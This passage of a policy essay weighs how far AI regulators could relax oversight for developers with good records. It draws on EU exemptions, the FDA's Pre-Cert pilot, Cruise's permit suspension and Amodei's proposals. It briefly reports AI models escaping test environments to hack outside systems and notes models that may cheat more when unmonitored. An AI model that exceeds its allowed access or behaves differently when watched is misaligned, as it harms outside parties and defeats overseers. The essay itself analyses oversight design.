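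These objections are serious, but they apply more to METR's ability to stop Anthropic than to its ability to inform everyone else. An evaluator that cannot block a model can still tell the public that the company's account of it is wrong. The ties do matter if METR's findings are used to decide which developers get lighter oversight. In that case, the government should choose the evaluators and guarantee their access by law.

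### Europe's exemption for similar models

The European Union has the legal baseline that the United States lacks. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. Most leading developers show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

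The code already contains a form of earned relief. A developer can skip the usual outside evaluation, and the risk report updates otherwise due every six months, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on simple tests of relevant capabilities. The developer must also have found no materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm, and know of no change in its design or safeguards that would add to the risk.

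Much more capable models can't qualify for this exemption, so it mainly covers cheaper or smaller versions of existing models, where another full evaluation would probably reveal the least. Neither a good reputation nor a long run of safe releases qualifies a model. The main weakness is that developers make the comparison themselves. Simple capability tests may also miss a change in conduct, such as a greater tendency to cheat when unmonitored. The Commission could address both problems by ordering full outside evaluations of a few randomly chosen exempt models.

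### The FDA's attempt to approve companies

Some people would go further and approve the developer instead of each model. They argue that a company with a strong safety culture will catch most faults itself, and that reviewers can't keep up with products that change every few weeks. METR has already assessed developers in roughly this way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies provided their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR calls this assessment "entity-based rather than model-specific" and plans to repeat it periodically, whether or not anyone has released a new model.

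The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to build an approval system for medical software on this principle. In July 2017 it announced a pilot of "precertification", or Pre-Cert, in which it would assess a company first and then review its products lightly or not at all. More than 100 companies applied. That September the FDA chose nine of very different sizes: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

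A company had to show excellence in patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", which meant looking for problems before users reported them. The FDA planned two levels of approval. A company that met all five criteria but had a short record could sell some low-risk software without review. One with a proven record could also sell some moderate-risk software without review. Riskier products would still get a streamlined review, and companies would share data on how their software performed in use.

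The FDA sensibly set out to test the lighter process before relying on it. Staff would apply it to products that had already been through a normal review, see whether they reached the same decision, and then try it on new applications. But existing law limited the pilot to the FDA's route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. The FDA found few suitable products and could not compel the companies to supply all the data it wanted. From 2018, three Democratic senators also questioned whether the FDA had the legal authority to run the pilot.

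The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that this kind of oversight would need new legislation. The pilot produced too few decisions to show whether approving companies is safe, so it is evidence about the legal and practical difficulties more than about the principle. It also illustrates how quickly an assessment of a company can go out of date, since Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in 2021 and Pear filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

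A narrower idea became law in December 2022, when Congress authorised the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device along with the device itself. The maker specifies what it will change and how it will test each change, and can then make the changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan. This approach would suit minor updates to AI models. The plan would have to limit changes by their effect on the model's test results, because a limit on computing power is easy to get around. As Tech Policy Press notes, cheap additional training can change what a model can do without taking it over a computing threshold.

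### What a developer's record can predict

A developer's habits affect how safe its models are. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An assessor who interviewed OpenAI's safety staff at the time might have learned about those warnings before anyone had a finished model to test.

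The objection to relying on such habits is that each stronger model may be able to do something no earlier one could. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, were so advanced that they prompted the executive order. Years of responsible releases could not have shown how a model with those skills would behave if a test accidentally gave it internet access.

A developer's record is also short. By the clean-run formula used for agents, ten releases without serious harm are compatible with a 26% chance of serious harm from each release. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 safe releases, or about 50 years at six releases a year. Even the 26% limit may be too low, because the formula assumes that every release carries the same risk. If the models are becoming more dangerous, the early releases are weak evidence about the next one.

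A developer's record is much better evidence about things it does often. A developer might send regulators dozens of reports a year, run the same agreed tests on every model and answer hundreds of questions from evaluators. Outsiders can check whether the reports were accurate and the tests properly run. A government could reasonably trust a reliable developer with more of this routine work while still treating each substantially stronger model as unproven.

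### Cruise and California's staged permits

California approves driverless car companies in stages, and the robotaxi company Cruise had passed nearly all of them before it lost its permits. A company first needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars with a safety driver. A second permit lets it test without a safety driver if it certifies that it has tried the cars in similar conditions, can communicate with them remotely and has given the emergency services a plan for dealing with them. A third permit lets the company offer the cars for public use. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them.

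Cruise received its driverless testing permit in October 2020 and its deployment permit a year later. In June 2022 the utilities commission let it charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, but only at night and at no more than 30 miles per hour. On 10 August 2023 the commission extended this permission to the whole city at all hours, although local officials objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

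By then Cruise had reported about five million driverless miles. The United States has roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so even if nobody had died, five million miles could not rule out a death rate more than 40 times the national rate. The record could show that the cars handled ordinary traffic, but not that they were safe in a rare emergency.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

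Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The DMV said that the video they played ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The staff didn't mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. The firm found no plan by Cruise's leaders to deceive regulators, and blamed poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

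On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate without a driver, citing the danger from the cars and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to an earlier stage of oversight without shutting it down. Its rival Waymo kept operating. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

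Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been completely honest, because the DMV also thought its cars were unsafe. But the fault was repairable, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to fix the software. Trust was harder to restore because approval at each stage had depended partly on what Cruise told its regulators. Once they doubted its account of one crash, they had reason to doubt the evidence behind its other permits.

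An AI developer can also create a false impression without saying anything untrue. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the confidential version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This is far less serious than leaving out an injured pedestrian, and Anthropic had shown METR the figures. But a regulator who read only the public version would have got the wrong idea of how much AI was speeding up the research, which directly affects how soon the next model will arrive.

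### When a developer reports its own failures

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Mascellino reports four such cases involving Anthropic's Claude models, which had reached the internet from evaluation environments. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. An overseer has to decide whether such disclosures should count against a developer or in its favour.

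Counting incidents can be misleading. Imagine that two developers' models each break out in one test run in 200. One developer does 1,000 runs and keeps full records, so it will find about five incidents. The other does 200 runs and notices only a fifth of what goes wrong, so it has an 82% chance of finding nothing. A scheme that rewards clean records would give more freedom to the developer that looked less carefully.

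Overseers should therefore avoid punishing developers for reporting incidents, but they can't ignore what the reports reveal. In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Similarly, an AI developer that promptly reports an unintended break-in might avoid a fine but lose the freedom that the incident put in doubt. For example, it might have to let an outsider confirm that its test network is sealed off before it runs another hacking test.

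Even this response gives a developer some reason to keep quiet. As in the standard economic account of enforcement, reporting is the cheaper choice only if it costs less than the penalty for hiding an incident multiplied by the chance that someone finds out. If a report costs 10 and the penalty is 100, a developer that expects outsiders to discover one hidden incident in 20 will save money by saying nothing. If embedded evaluators raise the chance to 30%, it will do better to report. Leniency thus works well only when outsiders have a good chance of learning the truth. (This treats the company as a pure calculator, and many employees would report a break-in because they think it right.)

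The overseer should also ask when each incident happened. If all four Claude cases came before Anthropic discovered that its test systems were connected to the internet, they reflect one failure that took several weeks to uncover. A break-in after the company believed it had fixed the problem would reflect much worse on its competence. The developer's candour is a good reason to believe its next report, but it isn't evidence that its next model will stay within the test environment.

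### Amodei's proposals and their critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to set a stronger baseline. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

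Such a law would give the government requirements it could relax, which it now lacks. The waiting period, for instance, would depend on how much stronger the new model is, so a modest improvement might need only a short wait. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have shown interest in AI legislation. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to be less receptive.

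Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and compulsory evaluators would burden it less than a rival that had none. Congress could address this by applying the law only to the most capable models and letting the government pick the evaluators. Rejecting outside testing altogether would also suit the largest developers, because it would leave them to judge themselves.

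Opponents of licensing also fear that politicians would abuse it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It prefers that developers voluntarily share new models with the Commerce Department's testing centre a few weeks before release. The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries that a president could favour allies' companies and hold back their competitors. Both concerns are reasonable after the events of June 2026, but those events happened under a voluntary system. Published standards, short deadlines for decisions and the right to go to court would protect developers better.

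Some critics think Anthropic asks for too little. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that Politico had obtained a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials would also have to convince a court that the danger was imminent.

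That is a defensible test for a permanent ban but a poor one for a short suspension. Suppose a 30-day delay costs a developer and its customers $200 million, while the model, if unsafe, would do $1 billion of damage. Under the threshold for suspending an organisation before anyone has proved fault, the delay is worthwhile once the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%. For damage of $10 billion, the figure is about 2%. A government that had to prove imminent danger would often have to wait until the probability was much higher.

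### Duties a good developer could shed

Once a baseline exists, the safest duties to relax are those that mainly repeat work. The table shows how a government might lighten them for a developer whose past reports and tests had passed outside checks.

| Duty | Lighter version | When the full duty returns |
|---|---|---|
| Written risk reports | One full report a year, with short updates for minor models | For any substantially stronger model, or after a misleading report |
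| Government access before release | 10 days instead of 30 | For any substantially stronger model, or one with new tools or freedoms |
| Safety tests | The developer reuses results from a very similar model | After a change outside an approved plan, or if the government picks the model for a random check |

If a developer releases six models a year and only one is a large advance, testing all of them with full access takes the government 180 days, or 30 days each. Under the lighter rules, the large advance still gets 30 days and the other five get ten each, for a total of 80. Fully examining one of those five, chosen at random, raises the total to 100 and would show whether the short reviews were missing anything. The government should spend much of the time it saves on the large advance.

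Incident reporting should stay compulsory for all developers, because a flaw that one developer reports could also exist in others' test systems. Prompt reporting of security breaches should likewise have stayed compulsory for Virginia's universities. The law should also protect employees who report what their company leaves out, as the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends for companies that use AI to automate their research. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and any one of them could have told the DMV.

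Outside access should stay too, because overseers need it to check whether a developer still deserves the lighter rules. Outsiders learned how close Anthropic's estimate was to two only because METR had access to the confidential report. Access also creates risks. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators who can see a developer's secrets should therefore have to meet the same security standards as the developer's staff.

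No record, however good, should exempt a developer from the power to stop a release or suspend a model already in use. The FDA could not make Pre-Cert work without new legal authority, while the DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after the crash. The Commerce Department also acted quickly against Anthropic, but it used a law meant for exports and had published no test for what made a model too dangerous. Congress could replace that improvised power with one that has stated grounds, an expiry date and a prompt court hearing. Careful developers would gain more from this than careless ones, because they could work out in advance how to keep their models on the market.
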